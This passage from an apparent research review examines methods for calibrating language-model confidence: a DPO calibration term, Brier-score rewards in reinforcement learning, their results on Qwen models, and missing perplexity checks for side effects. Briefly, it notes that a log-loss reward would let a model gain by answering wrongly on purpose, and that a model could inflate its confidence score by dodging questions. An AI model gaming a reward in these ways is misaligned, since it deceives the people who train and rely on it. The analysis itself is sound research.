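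However, this term is not lowest when confidence matches that chance. For a true chance of 0.7, the term is 0.42 at a confidence of 0.7 but only 0.30 at complete certainty. Using $\tilde z$ doesn't fix this. In the two-way example where a token comes next 70% of the time, the term's average value is 0.48 at a confidence of 70% and 0.41 at 100%. So on preferred responses the term rewards overconfidence, which is the opposite of flattening. On rejected responses it uses the reverse target and pushes down the probability of the tokens they contain, including ordinary words. The net effect on general text would be hard to predict from the formula.

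Calibration did improve in their tests on Qwen3 4B. Across five tasks, the calibration error ranged from 0.194 to 0.285 with plain DPO and from 0.151 to 0.260 with the extra term. Changes in accuracy ranged from −1.3 to +3.2 percentage points. When they trained on general-knowledge questions and tested on the same five tasks, the error again fell in every case, by 0.015 to 0.104. Since the formula does not favor calibrated probabilities, the improvement may come from the balance between its opposite effects on the two kinds of response.

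### Rewards for honest confidence

Reasoning models usually get a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which makes a confident guess as good as a cautious one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer and subtract the squared error of that number, which is the Brier score:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \bigl(q - \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\bigr)^2.$$

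If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.64 on average and one with a 50% chance earns 0.25, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Log loss would not work in place of the Brier score. It also rewards honest probabilities, but the model could earn more by giving a wrong answer on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, stated with 50% confidence, would earn $0.5 - 0.693 = -0.193$ on average. An answer certain to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, would earn 0.

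Damani and colleagues trained the pretrained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions about short passages, some with the key passages removed, and tested it on those and on six other sets:

| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.38 |
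| Correctness reward, second model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The second model came close to the best calibration on other tasks without changing the model that answers, but it doubles the number of large networks to run.

The calibration gains from the Brier reward transferred less well in other tests. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), a reward based only on the Brier score cut the calibration error of the post-trained Qwen2.5 7B from 0.42 to 0.16 on trivia questions, but left it at about 0.33 on grade-school mathematics. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the idea by having the model rate its reasoning as well as its answer.

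A reward of this kind affects every token the model wrote, from the reasoning to the confidence. Damani and colleagues did not use a KL penalty, which would have discouraged the model from drifting away from its starting point. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) trains the confidence tokens and the answer tokens with separate signals, so that a model can't improve its confidence score by dodging the question, but both signals still update the same weights. It doesn't use a KL penalty either.

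For mathematics problems, Damani and colleagues tried a brief round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning, using 500 worked examples that included an analysis of the uncertainty. The resulting model had the best calibration of the versions they tested, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly. The researchers suspect catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites older abilities.

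### Accuracy checks and text likelihood

Researchers have looked for side effects in these ways:

| Study | Model families | Checks for damage |
|---|---|---|
| Estienne and colleagues | Llama, Qwen | Error rate and log loss on category labels |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Llama 2, Mistral | Quality of the confidence with and without a KL penalty |
| *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* | Not compared by family | KL divergence from the original, win rates |
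| Xiao and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Vicuna, OLMo 2, Mistral | Accuracy, win rates, ranking of response pairs by probability |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 2 and 3, Mistral, Qwen2.5 | Accuracy on trained and new tasks |
| Parikh and colleagues | Qwen3 | Accuracy on trained and new tasks |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | Accuracy on trained and new tasks |

The main results of these papers don't include perplexity on unrelated text before and after training, so there are no figures by family to compare with those for random-number training. Kapoor and colleagues do report perplexity, but they tested it as a way to tell whether an answer is correct, and it worked poorly.

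Xiao and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect on text prediction. They computed the probability of whole responses and counted how often the model gave the preferred response in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. That share hardly changed. In Llama with CFT, for example, it went from 73.0% to 74.6%. But a change that affects both responses equally doesn't alter their ranking. If training cut the probability of every token by a tenth, two equally long responses would keep the same ranking, while perplexity would rise by 11%. The log probabilities used to rank the responses would have shown such a drop.

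Stable accuracy is even weaker evidence, because accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first. For instance, raising the temperature cut Qwen3 1.7B's perplexity by more than a quarter but could not have changed any of its greedy answers.

The likely direction of any change depends on the starting model. The four models that Xiao and colleagues recalibrated were overconfident after preference training. If this overconfidence extends to ordinary text, reducing it could raise the probability the models assign to that text, as may have happened with random-number training. Damani and colleagues started from a pretrained model, which should already be close to its best at predicting text, and did not constrain how far training could change it. Their model is therefore a good one to test for harm to text prediction. Scoring it on PALOMA alongside a version trained with only the correctness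 reward would separate the effect of the calibration reward from that of reinforcement learning in general.
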